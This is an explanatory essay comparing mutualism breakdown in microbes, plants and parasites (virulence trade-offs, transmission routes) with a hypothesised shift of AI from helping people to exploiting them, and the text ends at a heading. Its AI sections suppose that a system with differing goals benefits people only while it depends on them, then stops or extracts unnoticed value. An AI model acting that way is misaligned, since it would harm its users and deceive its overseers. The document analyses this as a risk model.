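# Mutualism breakdown in biology as an analogy for AI turning from benefactor to exploiter

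## How a helpful partner can become a harmful one, and why AI is compared to it

Mutualism breakdown is the biological term for the end of a relationship in which two species each did better together than apart. One example involves the bacterium *Phaeobacter inhibens*, which attaches itself to the single-celled ocean alga *Emiliania huxleyi*. *Dynamic metabolic exchange governs a marine algal-bacterial interaction* (Segev et al., 2016) reports that in laboratory cultures, the bacteria at first promoted the growth of the algae and later killed them. Both effects came from indole-3-acetic acid, a plant hormone that the bacteria produce in larger amounts when the algae release the amino acid tryptophan.

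Some writers on AI risk draw a parallel between such cases and AI. They suggest that an AI system might benefit people for as long as it depends on them and stop once it can manage alone. Biologists have found that mutualisms can fail in several quite different ways, and how much biology supports this prediction depends on what exactly goes wrong.

### Benefit, harm and the baseline

Biologists use the word symbiosis for organisms of different species living together, whether or not both benefit. The symbiont is the partner, usually the smaller, that lives in or on the other, which is called the host. In a mutualism, each partner has higher fitness, meaning survival and reproduction, than it would without the other. In parasitism, one partner's fitness rises and the other's falls. Drew, Stevens and King (2021), in *Microbial evolution and transitions along the parasite–mutualist continuum*,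 treat mutualism and parasitism as ends of a scale, with commensals, which benefit from a host without detectably harming it, in the middle. A pair of species can move along the scale as the harms and benefits change, sometimes within one organism's lifetime.

The baseline in these definitions is life without the partner, so a partner can become much less helpful without becoming harmful. Suppose a host leaves ten offspring when it lives alone and fourteen with a symbiont. If the symbiont later contributes less and the host leaves eleven, the host has lost three-quarters of the benefit, but the relationship is still a mutualism. It becomes parasitism only when the host leaves fewer than ten.

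Drew and colleagues point out that few studies test whether the symbiont gains anything, and that some supposed mutualisms may be hosts exploiting their symbionts. Dependence also makes it hard to test whether the host benefits. A host that has lost the ability to live alone dies when an experimenter removes its symbiont, so almost any symbiont looks like a benefactor by that test, including one that takes most of what the host produces.

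### Exploitation, abandonment and extinction

A mutualism can become exploitation when one partner keeps taking the benefits but returns so little that the other is worse off for the relationship. Biologists use the term "cheater" for a partner that takes the benefits and returns less than others do. The pressure to cheat is always present because helping takes resources, so selection acts on each partner to minimise its investment, according to *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (2019).

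A mutualism can also end in abandonment, when one partner leaves and lives without the other. Some Actinobacteria that once lived with ants have become free-living again. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (Kiers et al., 2010) adds the case of a partner that switches to a new species, which has the same effect on the partner left behind. Finally, a mutualism can end because one partner goes extinct.

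A mutualism can end in abandonment and extinction at once. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* (Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with two engineered strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One could not make the amino acid isoleucine and the other could not make methionine, so each depended on what its partner leaked. The researchers exposed 96 mixed populations to a lethal stress, half to salt and half to a toxic phenol compound, and followed them for about 80 generations. Eighteen populations died out. The other 78 collapsed and then recovered, but only the isoleucine-requiring strain survived in them. It had acquired mutations that let it make isoleucine by another route, while the methionine-requiring strain had not become independent and died out. *E. coli* that could make both amino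 acids from the start never declined under the same stresses, so the survivors had recovered mainly by ceasing to depend on their partner, with little sign of any special resistance to salt or phenol.

According to Drew and colleagues, shifts from mutualism to parasitism appear to be rare, and symbionts more often return to living independently. The evidence comes largely from family trees of living species, which biologists use to infer how the ancestors lived. These inferences are less reliable for more distant ancestors, and they miss any lineage that became parasitic and went extinct along with its host. Still, an argument from biological precedent should give abandonment at least as much weight as exploitation. Being abandoned is not necessarily less harmful, as the methionine-requiring strain illustrates.

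### Selection, conditional behaviour and changed circumstances

The forms of breakdown describe how a relationship ends, but not what changed to end it. Three mechanisms for that change need to be distinguished.

One way a helpful partner can become harmful is selection, in which harmful or less helpful variants replace the helpful ones over generations. Clover and the soil bacteria called rhizobia provide a well-measured case. Rhizobia live in nodules on the plant's roots and convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, in exchange for carbon. Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, took soil from plots in Michigan that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 33 years and from neighbouring plots that had received none. They inoculated clover seedlings with one soil or the other and gave them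 no nitrogen. Since the pots were otherwise alike, any difference in growth between the two groups had to come from what was living in the soil. A low-quality version of the DNA that carries the partnership genes was more than 28 times as common in nodules from the fertilised soil as in those from the unfertilised soil. This evolutionary change accounted for about half of the growth that the clover lost. The other half was lost because the clover's preferred partner had become about three times rarer in the fertilised field soil, an ecological change that made plants less likely to encounter it.

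A partner can also turn harmful when the same individual changes its behaviour. A conditional strategy is a fixed rule or capacity that makes an organism act differently in different circumstances without any genetic change, and *Phaeobacter* has one. *The Jekyll-and-Hyde chemistry of Phaeobacter gallaeciensis* (Seyedsayamdost and colleagues, 2011), which uses an alternative name for the species, showed that it starts to make potent algae-killing compounds when it meets p-coumaric acid, which ageing algae release. A related bacterium, *Sulfitobacter* D7, coexists with *E. huxleyi* while the alga is growing and kills it when growth stops. *Bacterial lifestyle switch in response to algal metabolites* (Barak-Gavish, Dassa and colleagues, 2023) traced the switch to a sulphur compound that the alga produces, and found that benzoate, an algal product on which the bacteria grow, holds the switch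 back. When the researchers added the sulphur compound to fluid from a growing algal culture, the activity of 968 bacterial genes changed within a day, whereas the clover's partners declined over 33 years.

Finally, a partner can become harmful without changing its behavior, when a change in the environment makes that behavior less useful. Plasmids, small pieces of DNA that live inside bacteria and pass between them, are much like symbionts in this respect. A plasmid that carries genes for antibiotic resistance saves its host when the antibiotic is present. When the drug is gone, the plasmid is still a burden to the host but no longer benefits it. Some plasmids also make the host cell produce a long-lived poison and a short-lived antidote, so a daughter cell that fails to inherit the plasmid dies, which makes it hard for the bacteria to get rid of a plasmid they no longer need.

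These mechanisms call for different kinds of monitoring. If selection is at work, repeated sampling of the population can show the more harmful variants becoming more common. Sampling would not reveal a conditional strategy in this way, because the bacteria in a thriving culture are the same ones that will later kill it. A long record of good behaviour is then evidence of how the partner behaves under the conditions observed, but only weak evidence of how it will behave under others. If only the circumstances have changed, even careful study of the partner will reveal nothing new.

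### The claim about AI and its ancestry

In the AI version of the argument, a system has goals that differ from those of the people around it. To pursue them, it needs things that people supply, such as chips, electricity and repairs. Prosperous, cooperative people supply more of these than poor or hostile ones, so the system has a reason to keep people well off even though it does not value their welfare. Once machines can supply the same things, that reason disappears and the benefits may stop.

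In this form of the argument, the AI follows a conditional strategy, since its goals stay the same and only its situation changes. Another form relies on selection and does not require any AI to plan. Helpful systems become common while people decide which systems to copy and repair, and they lose that advantage when people no longer decide. Both arguments have now been modeled formally, the first as bargaining between humans and AI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models the second.

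The underlying idea goes back at least to June 1863, when a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*. Butler argued that machines were evolving under human hands and would in time become humanity's superiors. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and the machines would "treat us kindly" because they would need people to feed them, mend them and help produce new ones. Machines would depend entirely on people to reproduce only until they developed reproductive organs of their own. Butler thought that day remote, but observed that people had every interest in bringing it about. His reasoning is inconsistent. A few lines earlier, Butler says that people will always breed the machines, and he ends by urging readers to destroy every machine immediately.

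Dependence alone does not support Butler's conclusion. A tapeworm depends completely on its host and still harms it. Butler's own examples of kind treatment include cattle and sheep, which people kill and eat, so he has to add that machines, at least, could not do the same to us. Lo and Zhao also point out that if an AI system makes people richer, people may support all AI more generously, including systems that contributed nothing and never took on the burden of helping. In their analysis, dependence favours helpful systems only if people direct their support, such as restoring systems after a failure, towards the systems that have benefited them.

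The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990) predicted in *Artificial Life* that organisms designed by humans, able to reproduce and evolve, would appear within fifty to a hundred years. They saw computer viruses as an early sign. Computer viruses cannot exist without people to write them, but Farmer and Belin did not think this ruled out their being alive, since many natural organisms also depend on others to exist. They expected that people would at first modify the "genomes" of such organisms for commercial purposes, and they called this a symbiotic evolution, in which one species engineers another for the advantage of both. Later, the organisms could gain control of their own genomes, becoming self-modifying, autonomous tools that might compete with humans.

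Like Butler, Farmer and Belin placed the turning point at the moment when machines take over their own reproduction. They disagreed with him about why machines would be useful to people before then. Butler's explanation was that machines needed people, while Farmer and Belin's was that people would design machines to serve them. This explains why Farmer and Belin urged people to shape the "innate drives" of artificial organisms while they still could.

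### Who is the host?

Butler also wrote that humans and machines relied on each other for innumerable benefits, and that more people every day were spending their lives tending machines. This mutual dependence means it is not obvious which is the host. People build, power and maintain the hardware that AI systems run on, and in that respect people are the host and AI is the symbiont. But people also come to rely on AI, and a society that could not feed itself or keep its records without AI would live inside a machine system somewhat as a symbiont lives inside a body.

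The choice of label matters less than keeping the two kinds of dependence separate, because they inform different predictions. AI's dependence on people helps predict when an AI would stop helping. As that dependence shrinks, the AI has less reason to help, and people have less power to favour the systems that do. People's dependence on AI helps predict how much they would lose when the help stopped, and whether they could refuse bad terms before then. A society that had kept its old skills and institutions would fall back to roughly where it would have been without AI, while one that had lost them would fall further. People could therefore be better off with AI in every year that the relationship lasts, and still be worse off after it ends than if it had never begun.

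*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) models a person, a chatbot and the person's surroundings as three players in a repeated game. The person can learn from the surroundings, which takes effort, or ask the chatbot, which is easier but less likely to give a high-quality answer. Each question gives the chatbot information about the person and the surroundings, so its replies fit the person better. Meanwhile the person gets out of practice, so learning from the surroundings takes more effort and the chatbot is more often the easier choice. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call the end state parasitic because the chatbot has gained information and the person has lost the ability to work without the chatbot. They propose detecting this state with measures from information theory, such as mutual information, which is how much knowing one party's state reduces uncertainty about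 the other's.

They tested the measures only on simulated learners whose knowledge was either good or poor, so the work offers a method but no findings about actual chatbots. The method also does not test for net harm, the strictest part of the biological definition. Mutual information measures how tightly two parties are coupled, and a mutualism can be as tightly coupled as a parasitism. To call a chatbot a parasite, a researcher would have to show that its users do worse than they would without it. Someone who has forgotten how to look things up but gets more done overall does not meet that test. The scenario still describes a harm that Butler's argument leaves out. The machine in it never becomes independent, since the person remains its only source of information about the surroundings, and the damage comes entirely from the person's growing reliance on the machine.

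## How selection sets the harm a parasite does

Selection can make a symbiont more or less harmful to its host. Biologists have developed a large body of theory about when it does each, to explain why some parasites kill most of the hosts they infect while others barely affect them. The prediction that bears most directly on AI is that parasites evolve to do more harm when their hosts would not have lasted long anyway.

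Early theorists thought parasites evolved towards harmlessness, because harming the host seemed a poor strategy for long-term survival. According to Bull and Lauring (2014), in *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution*, biologists began to challenge this view in the mid-twentieth century, when they considered competition between strains of the same parasite. A strain that spares its hosts may lose to one that harms them but infects more of them. In 1982 the biologists Roy Anderson and Robert May expressed this idea mathematically in what is now known as the trade-off theory of virulence.

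### The trade-off and its optimum

The theory measures a strain's success by R0, the average number of new infections one infected host causes when all other hosts are uninfected. R0 is the rate at which the host infects others multiplied by the time the infection lasts. Let v be virulence, measured here as the extra death rate the parasite causes, and let M be the rate at which infections end for other reasons, such as recovery or an unrelated death. An infection then lasts 1/(M + v) on average.

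If virulence could change without affecting anything else, R0 would be highest at v = 0. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, explain why most models assume that it cannot. A parasite that multiplies faster inside its host is more likely to reach new hosts, but also more likely to kill the one it has. Suppose that the rate of spread rises with the square root of virulence, so that a strain has to be four times as virulent to spread twice as fast. Then

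R0 = B√v / (M + v)

where B is a constant that depends on how many uninfected hosts there are and how easily the parasite passes between them. The slope of R0 with respect to v is

B(M − v) / [2√v (M + v)²]

which is positive when v is less than M and negative when v is greater. R0 therefore peaks at v = M.

Selection favours the strain with the highest R0 because that strain can persist with fewer uninfected hosts than any rival needs. As it spreads, it uses up uninfected hosts until each infection leads to only one more, and by then too few are left to sustain any rival. This argument assumes that strains never share a host and that the numbers of infected and uninfected hosts have had time to settle.

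The table shows the formula's results for B = 2. Even a harmless infection lasts only ten days on average when M is 0.1 per day, and five days when M is 0.2.

| Virulence v (per day) | New infections per day | R0 when M = 0.1 | R0 when M = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.32 | 2.53 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 2.98 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 3.16 | 2.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 2.98 | 2.24 |
| 0.4 | 1.26 | 2.53 | 2.11 |

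With M = 0.1, the best strain has a virulence of 0.1. A strain twice as virulent spreads faster each day but loses its hosts too soon. With M = 0.2, that strain becomes the best, because its hosts would have been lost sooner anyway and it loses fewer days of spread by killing them. In general, selection favours taking more from a host that will soon be gone.

The square root is only a convenient choice. If the rate of spread rises as v to the power a, with a between 0 and 1, the optimum is v = aM/(1 − a), so doubling M still doubles the optimal virulence. If the rate of spread rises in direct proportion to v, there is no optimum. R0 keeps rising with v, and pathogens evolve maximum virulence, as *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* (2021) notes.

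At the optimum, the parasite kills its host in a fraction a of infections, whatever the value of M. In the square-root example, that fraction is one half at both M = 0.1 and M = 0.2, even though virulence doubles. A researcher who recorded only the share of infected hosts that died would therefore miss the doubling. Cressler and colleagues warn that this kind of mismatch between theory and measurement is common, because experimenters seldom measure the quantities in the theory.

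### Experiments with shorter-lived hosts

Experimenters can test the prediction about short-lived hosts by controlling when the hosts die. Nidelet, Koella and Kaltz (2009), in *Effects of shortened host life span on the evolution of parasite life*, did this with a bacterium that infects the single-celled organism *Paramecium*. They killed some host cultures 11 days after infection and others after 14 days, each time using the surviving parasites to infect fresh hosts. After 13 rounds, or about 300 parasite generations, they started new host lines from single infected cells. Parasites from the early-killing treatment wiped out 32.0% of these lines, compared with 17.8% for the late-killing treatment, and began producing infectious forms about half a day sooner.

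These averages fit the theory, but the pattern within each treatment fits less well. The parasites that multiplied fastest in the first week tended to be less virulent later, whereas the theory predicts that they would be more virulent.

In *Complex interactions in the life cycle of a simple parasite*, Silva and Koella (2025) found the opposite of the theory's prediction that early transmission should select for greater virulence. They infected mosquitoes with a microsporidian, a fungus-like parasite that spreads by spores, and for six generations passed on spores from either the first 50 females to die or the last 50. The late-transmission parasites became the more virulent ones, killing adult mosquitoes sooner and producing spores earlier. Silva and Koella attribute this to the parasites' longer stay in the host, which gave them more time to compete with each other. The experiment also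 removed much of the usual disadvantage of virulence, because the researchers collected the spores from dead mosquitoes, so a parasite that killed its host lost no opportunity to spread.

In *Markets as drivers of selection for highly virulent poultry pathogens*, Sheen, Rasambainarivo and colleagues (2024) applied the same reasoning to live-bird markets, where traders sell and slaughter birds quickly. They used a model to calculate the best virulence for a virus under many possible trade-off curves. In their main set of curves, slowing the turnover of birds to the rate found on farms lowered the optimum in 72% of cases and raised it in none. Because the model assumes the trade-off, these results show what the theory implies for markets but are not independent evidence for the theory.

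### Several strains in one host

Silva and Koella's explanation points to a weakness in the simple model, which assumes that each host carries only one strain. When unrelated strains share a host, a strain that takes less does not save the host for its own later use, because its rivals take what it leaves. Selection then favours greater virulence than the model predicts. Cressler and colleagues cite experiments on rodent malaria in which the most virulent strain dominated mixed infections. If the parasites sharing a host are close relatives, selection favours restraint, because a longer-lived host benefits parasites that carry the same genes.

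When strains share a host, shorter host lifespans can favour less harmful parasites instead of more harmful ones. If hosts die sooner, fewer of them are infected at any one time, so strains meet in the same host less often and the pressure to outgrow rivals weakens. Theorists have used this to explain an experiment on water fleas in which the parasite evolved to be less virulent when researchers repeatedly replaced 80% of the hosts. Sheen and colleagues accept that multiple infection might reverse their result too. A shorter partnership therefore favours heavier extraction only if changes in competition inside the host do not outweigh the effect of the shorter lifespan.

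### The early phase of an epidemic

The simple model also assumes that the numbers of infected and uninfected hosts have settled. At the start of an epidemic, uninfected hosts are plentiful, and selection favours the strain that multiplies fastest per day, even if each of its infections leads to fewer others in total. In the worked example, the number of infections grows at a daily rate of B√v − (M + v). With B = 2 and M = 0.1, this rate is highest at v = 1, ten times the virulence that maximises R0. The strain with v = 1 has an R0 of 1.8, compared with 3.2 for the strain with v = 0.1, but it initially grows at 0.90 per day, compared with 0.43.

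Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics*, watched selection change direction in this way in phage lambda, a virus of the bacterium *E. coli*. After entering a cell, the virus can either insert its DNA into the cell's chromosome, so that the daughter cells inherit it, or multiply at once and burst the cell. The ordinary virus mostly spreads by inheritance, while a mutant called λcI857 mostly spreads by bursting cells. The researchers began with equal numbers of cells carrying each virus.

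In cultures where 1% of the cells were infected at the start, the infection reached nearly all of them in about ten hours. The mutant quickly outnumbered the ordinary virus, but its share began to fall after seven hours. In cultures where every cell was infected at the start, the mutant's share fell immediately. A second experiment started with 1%, 10% or 99% of cells infected, and the mutant's peak was lower when more cells were infected at the start.

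Benhamou, Blanquart and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics*, later fitted a more detailed model to these data. They estimated an R0 of 2.20 for the mutant and 1.48 for the ordinary virus, although the mutant always loses in the long run. Once no uninfected cells remain, a virus can persist only inside the cells it already occupies, and the mutant destroyed those more than four times as fast as the ordinary virus did. At the estimated rates, the ratio of mutant to ordinary virus would then halve about every three days. R0 was a good guide to which virus would win only while there were new hosts to infect, because afterwards the ordinary virus could still be passed on when its host cells divided.

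### Survival outside the host

In the simple model, a parasite stops spreading when its host dies. But some parasites leave spores or particles that stay infectious for months, so they lose less when the host dies, and we might expect selection to favour greater virulence. Biologists call this idea the Curse of the Pharaoh, after Lord Carnarvon, who died after entering Tutankhamun's tomb. In the first mathematical models, the prediction held only while the numbers of hosts and parasites were still changing. Cressler and colleagues report that in later models it also held under other conditions, such as when parasites spread only after the host dies.

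The evidence is mixed. Among 16 human respiratory parasites, those that lasted longer outside the body, such as the smallpox virus, tended to kill a larger share of the people they infected. But in *Virulence Evolution*, Silva and Koella (2025) stored spores from their mosquito parasites for up to 90 days, and the more virulent lines lost more of their ability to infect new hosts. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* (2021) compiled 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment and found no common relationship between virulence and transmission.

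### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The best-known evidence for the trade-off comes from an attempt to rid Australia of European rabbits. In 1950 scientists released a strain of myxoma virus that killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. Within months it had killed tens if not hundreds of millions of rabbits (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, 2022). Within two years, slightly weaker strains had become dominant in the wild, even though people kept releasing the original (*Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, 2012).

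Researchers could follow these changes because they tested viruses from the field on laboratory rabbits, which had not evolved resistance. The original virus killed a rabbit in about 10 to 12 days. Most of the viruses collected between 1951 and 1980 had intermediate virulence, which still meant killing 60 to 95% of laboratory rabbits, with average survival times of 17 to 28 days. Mosquitoes and fleas pick up the virus from sores on the rabbit's skin, so they had more chances to pick it up from a rabbit that lived longer. Very weak strains also did poorly, because the rabbit's immune system could control them.

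Anderson and May used the rabbit data to show that a virus of intermediate virulence would have the highest R0. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* (2008) points out that they assumed all strains were equally infectious at any moment and that virulent strains benefited because hosts recovered from them more slowly, which is a different trade-off from the one in the formula above. Eduardo Massad later used data showing that more virulent strains were also more infectious, except at the highest levels of virulence, and again found an intermediate optimum. The rabbit data support a balance between the costs and benefits of virulence, but they don't show which benefit mattered most.

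Virulence did not stay at the intermediate level, because the optimum depends on the host and the rabbits evolved resistance. By the 1990s, some Australian viruses were killing laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had. Kerr and colleagues tested five viruses collected in 2012 on fully susceptible rabbits, and three of the viruses killed every animal, often after bacteria had spread through the body unchecked by the immune system. They interpret the change as an arms race in which the rabbits evolved stronger immune defences and the virus evolved to suppress them.

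### How often the trade-off appears

Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues (2019), in *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission*, looked for the trade-off beyond myxoma, across animal diseases. They examined 6,122 studies and found 29 with usable data. Parasites that multiplied faster inside the host did more harm and also spread more. But the nine studies that compared virulence with transmission directly showed no significant relationship, and only one study, Anderson and May's on myxoma, had usable data on virulence and recovery. These are too few studies to provide much evidence against the trade-off.

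The evidence is mixed. In a bacterial disease of house finches, strains that caused more swelling around the eyes spread faster to healthy birds, according to *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* (2020). In *Growth rate, transmission mode and virulence in human pathogens* (2017), Leggett, Cornwallis and colleagues compared 61 human pathogens and found that the slower-growing ones were more virulent, the reverse of what they had expected. But they compared different species, and the theory is about competing strains of one species, which are more likely to face the same trade-off.

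Bull and Lauring raise a more serious difficulty. Many common human viruses spread very well and kill between one in a hundred and one in a thousand of the people they infect. If host death were what limited these viruses, a somewhat more virulent and more infectious strain should have replaced them. In the worked example, the optimum falls where 1% of infections are fatal only if the exponent a is 0.01. Virulence would then have almost no effect on spread, since doubling it would increase the rate of spread by only 0.7%.

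Bull and Lauring conclude that something else usually limits these viruses, such as the immune system or how fast a virus can copy itself. *Death is overrated* (2023) raises the possibility that detection of the infection also helps drive the evolution of virulence. If people isolate or cull hosts that look sick, visible symptoms can end a parasite's spread long before the host would have died.

### Harm as an accident

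In the trade-off theory, harm comes with something that benefits the parasite, but some harm brings the parasite no benefit. Myxoma virus evolved in a South American rabbit, the tapeti, in which it causes a small and mostly harmless skin growth. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* traces its deadliness in European rabbits to proteins that had evolved to help it persist in the tapeti by holding off the immune system. In the new host, the same proteins overwhelmed the immune system. The virus had not been selected to kill European rabbits, and once it began evolving in them, selection first favoured strains that killed more slowly.

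The harm a symbiont does in a new setting may therefore be a poor guide to what selection favours there. Virulence should settle at the optimum after many generations of competition, but a parasite that has just changed hosts can start far above or below it.

### What carries over to AI

When the model is applied to AI, M is the rate at which people stop using a system for reasons unrelated to how much it takes from them, for example because its developer retires it. Virulence is the extra rate at which they leave because of what it takes. If extracting more money or data from users helps a variant of the system win new ones, a shorter expected partnership favours heavier extraction. A variant that drives its users away loses little if most of them would have switched to a newer system within months anyway, but a great deal if they would have stayed for ten years.

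For this to work, variants must compete to spread and pass on their differences in how much they take. Acevedo and colleagues likewise state that parasite strains of differing virulence must compete. Taking more must also help a variant spread, which has proved hard to confirm in parasites. Whether AI variants compete in this way is a separate question. A single AI system might also take more as it foresaw the end of a partnership, but that would be a conditional strategy, and experiments on selection among strains provide no evidence for it.

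People can leave an AI system only over losses they notice. Extraction they don't notice does not shorten the partnership, so the model puts no limit on it. The formula also leaves out any benefit to the host, so it can show when selection favours taking more, but not when a mutualism has become parasitism.

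## What changes when a symbiont can spread to new hosts

In the trade-off theory, a parasite can leave its host only by infecting another. Many symbionts also pass from a host to its offspring, which biologists call vertical transmission, and some spread in no other way. If a bacterium travels only in an insect's eggs, anything that reduces the number of infected young also reduces the bacterium's chances to spread. Horizontal transmission, between hosts that are not parent and offspring, makes a symbiont less dependent on its host's reproduction. *Vertical and horizontal transmission of plant viruses* (García-Ordóñez and Pagán, 2024) describes the continuum hypothesis, which predicts that symbionts that rely on inheritance should evolve to be mild or helpful, and those that rely on infection should evolve to be more harmful.

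### How much an inherited symbiont has to help

Suppose that only mothers pass on the symbiont. Let F be the number of offspring an infected female leaves compared with an uninfected one, and let μ be the fraction of her offspring that escape infection. Turelli, Katznelson and Ginsberg (2022), in *Why Wolbachia-induced cytoplasmic incompatibility is so common*, give the condition for a rare infection to increase:

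F(1 − μ) > 1

In a population of steady size, an uninfected female leaves one daughter on average. An infected female leaves F daughters, of whom F(1 − μ) are infected. If F(1 − μ) is below one, the number of infected females falls each generation, and if F(1 − μ) is exactly one, the number stays the same.

With 95% transmission, F must be at least 1/0.95, or about 1.053, which means the host has to gain about 5.3%. A symbiont that had no effect on its host would lose 5% of its carriers each generation and half of them in about fourteen generations. The required gain is what remains after subtracting the burden of carrying the symbiont. *Positive selection on mitochondria may eliminate heritable microbes from arthropod populations* includes this subtraction explicitly in an equivalent formula.

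The table shows how quickly the required benefit rises as transmission gets worse. The last column uses another result from Turelli and colleagues, that a helpful infection settles at a frequency of 1 − μF/(F − 1).

| Offspring infected | Net benefit the host must gain | Share of hosts infected in the long run if the benefit is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 100% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 89% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 45% |
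| 90% | 11.1% | 0% |
| 80% | 25.0% | 0% |

A symbiont that passes only from parent to offspring, and neither helps nor harms its host, can persist only if it reaches every offspring. Even one that gives its host a 10% advantage dies out if it misses a tenth of the offspring.

### Adding a horizontal route

Now suppose that each infected host also infects h new hosts per generation while uninfected hosts are plentiful, and that the new hosts pass the symbiont on as well as the old ones do. The condition becomes

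F(1 − μ) + h > 1

At 95% transmission, a symbiont that does nothing for its host can now spread if h is above 0.05, or one new infection per twenty infected hosts. If h is 0.3, the symbiont can spread even if it reduces its host's offspring by up to 26%.

Any horizontal route lowers the benefit that the symbiont must provide, but only a fast enough route removes the requirement. *The Intracellular Bacterium Wolbachia Uses Parasitoid Wasps as Phoretic Vectors* reaches the same conclusion with a model of *Wolbachia*, a common inherited bacterium of insects. Wasps that attack young whiteflies can carry the bacterium from one whitefly to another. A contaminated wasp stays infectious for about two days, and about a third of the young whiteflies survive an attack, so transmission is possible but limited. In the model, the fate of the infection depends on the rate of transmission by wasps.

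The value of h also falls as an infection spreads, because fewer uninfected hosts remain. Cressler and colleagues explain that inheritance then accounts for a growing share of transmission. Once every host is infected, inheritance is the only route left, unless hosts can catch a second infection. Models of symbionts with both routes therefore predict that virulence falls in the long run, whichever route was more common at the start. Virulence did fall in the phage lambda experiments.

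### Experiments that change the route

Experimenters can favour one route of transmission by controlling which hosts a symbiont meets. James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice did so in 1991 with a filamentous phage, a thread-like virus that releases new particles without killing its host bacterium and also passes to daughter cells when the host divides. The phage carried a gene for antibiotic resistance, so it could readily benefit its host. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, cite this work as evidence that such phages can evolve to help their bacteria more. According to National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends*, when Bull's team favoured vertical transmission, the viruses became much milder within a few dozen generations.

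Shapiro and colleagues tested whether benefits could arise without an added resistance gene. They unexpectedly found that the filamentous phage M13 was already a mutualist under their conditions, since infected *E. coli* grew faster and to higher density than uninfected cells. They then kept 18 populations in each of four treatments for 20 daily transfers. In the first treatment, they added no new bacteria, so the phage spread mostly by inheritance. In two others, uninfected bacteria made up about 1% or 50% of the cells at the start of each day. In the last, they discarded the old bacteria every day and gave the phage only uninfected ones.

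Phages from the last treatment did not differ significantly from the original phage in their effect on the original bacteria, although the continuum hypothesis predicts that they should have become the most harmful. Original bacteria infected with phages from the other three treatments reached a lower density than uninfected ones. Yet one of those three treatments, in which 1% of hosts were new and the phage could use both routes, produced the fastest-growing bacteria. A phage could thus live with fast-growing bacteria that had evolved alongside it and be a parasite of their ancestors. It is unclear how much the phage still contributed to the evolved bacteria, because the team had no good way to remove it and measure their growth alone.

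Unexpectedly, 15 of the 18 populations in the treatment that relied on inheritance also stopped producing phage. A newly infected cell contains about 30 to 50 copies of the phage's DNA, but the number drops to between 5 and 15 after cell division, and nothing ensures that every daughter cell gets a copy. In a model without evolution, Shapiro and colleagues found that even a helpful phage could disappear when cells retained it more than 90% of the time, which is an example of the persistence condition. The small daily supply of new hosts in the 1% treatment was enough to prevent the loss.

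The continuum hypothesis found more support in an experiment on *Parachlamydia*, a bacterium that lives inside amoebae and is related to the chlamydia that infects people. *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum* (Herrera, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) describes how the researchers maintained the bacterium for 14 months under two regimes. In one, they let infected amoebae keep dividing and removed the bacterium's infectious form from the liquid every day, so the bacterium spread mainly by inheritance for about 525 generations. In the other, they collected the infectious form every week, used it to infect fresh amoebae and threw the old ones away, for about 560 generations.

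Amoebae infected with bacteria from the horizontal regime grew at about half the rate of uninfected amoebae, while bacteria from the vertical regime caused no detectable slowdown. Six hours after infection, amoebae given bacteria from the horizontal regime also contained twice as many bacteria as those given bacteria from the vertical regime. The growth test did not include the original bacteria, so it shows the difference between the two lines but not how much each had changed.

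Selection could act on variants that existed before the transmission route changed, and these accounted for most of the genetic change. Of the 1,436 variants in the founding population, 1,161 became markedly more common in the horizontal line than in the vertical one. Only nine new variants appeared in the horizontal line.

Pagán, Montes and colleagues (2014) ran a similar comparison in *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus*, using cucumber mosaic virus in the small plant *Arabidopsis*. Aphids normally carry this virus between plants, but it also infects some seeds. The researchers passed five separate lines of each of three strains through five rounds of vertical, horizontal or alternating transmission. They then infected plants from the original seed stock and measured virulence as the share of seed weight the plants lost to infection.

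| Virus strain | Original virus | After vertical transmission | After horizontal transmission | After alternating transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fny | 75% | 58% | 74% | 56% |
| LS | 76% | 60% | 78% | 62% |
| De72 | 68% | 60% | 70% | 61% |

Vertical transmission made Fny and LS less harmful, although the drop in De72 was not statistically significant. Horizontal transmission did not change the virulence of any of the three. Alternating the two routes reduced harm about as much as vertical transmission alone. The plants also evolved. After five rounds of vertical transmission, infected plants from those lines lost only 28 to 35% of their seed weight.

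A milder virus is still far from being a mutualist. After vertical transmission, plants infected with Fny produced 42% of the normal seed weight, and about 12% of their seeds were infected. If seed weight tracks seed number, F(1 − μ) is about 0.05. It needs to be 1, so without aphids the virus would vanish from a natural population almost at once. It lasted through the experiment only because the researchers kept each line going in infected plants.

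García-Ordóñez and Pagán found that 74% of about 25 studies of plant viruses supported the continuum hypothesis, but many of those studies were not designed to test it. One that was, on barley stripe mosaic virus, found the full pattern after only three or four rounds. Vertical transmission reduced virulence, while horizontal transmission increased it and made the virus worse at entering seeds. Together with the experiments on *Parachlamydia* and cucumber mosaic virus, this suggests that switching to inheritance reduces harm more dependably than switching to infection increases it, though the M13 results don't fit either half of the prediction well.

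### Wolbachia in California

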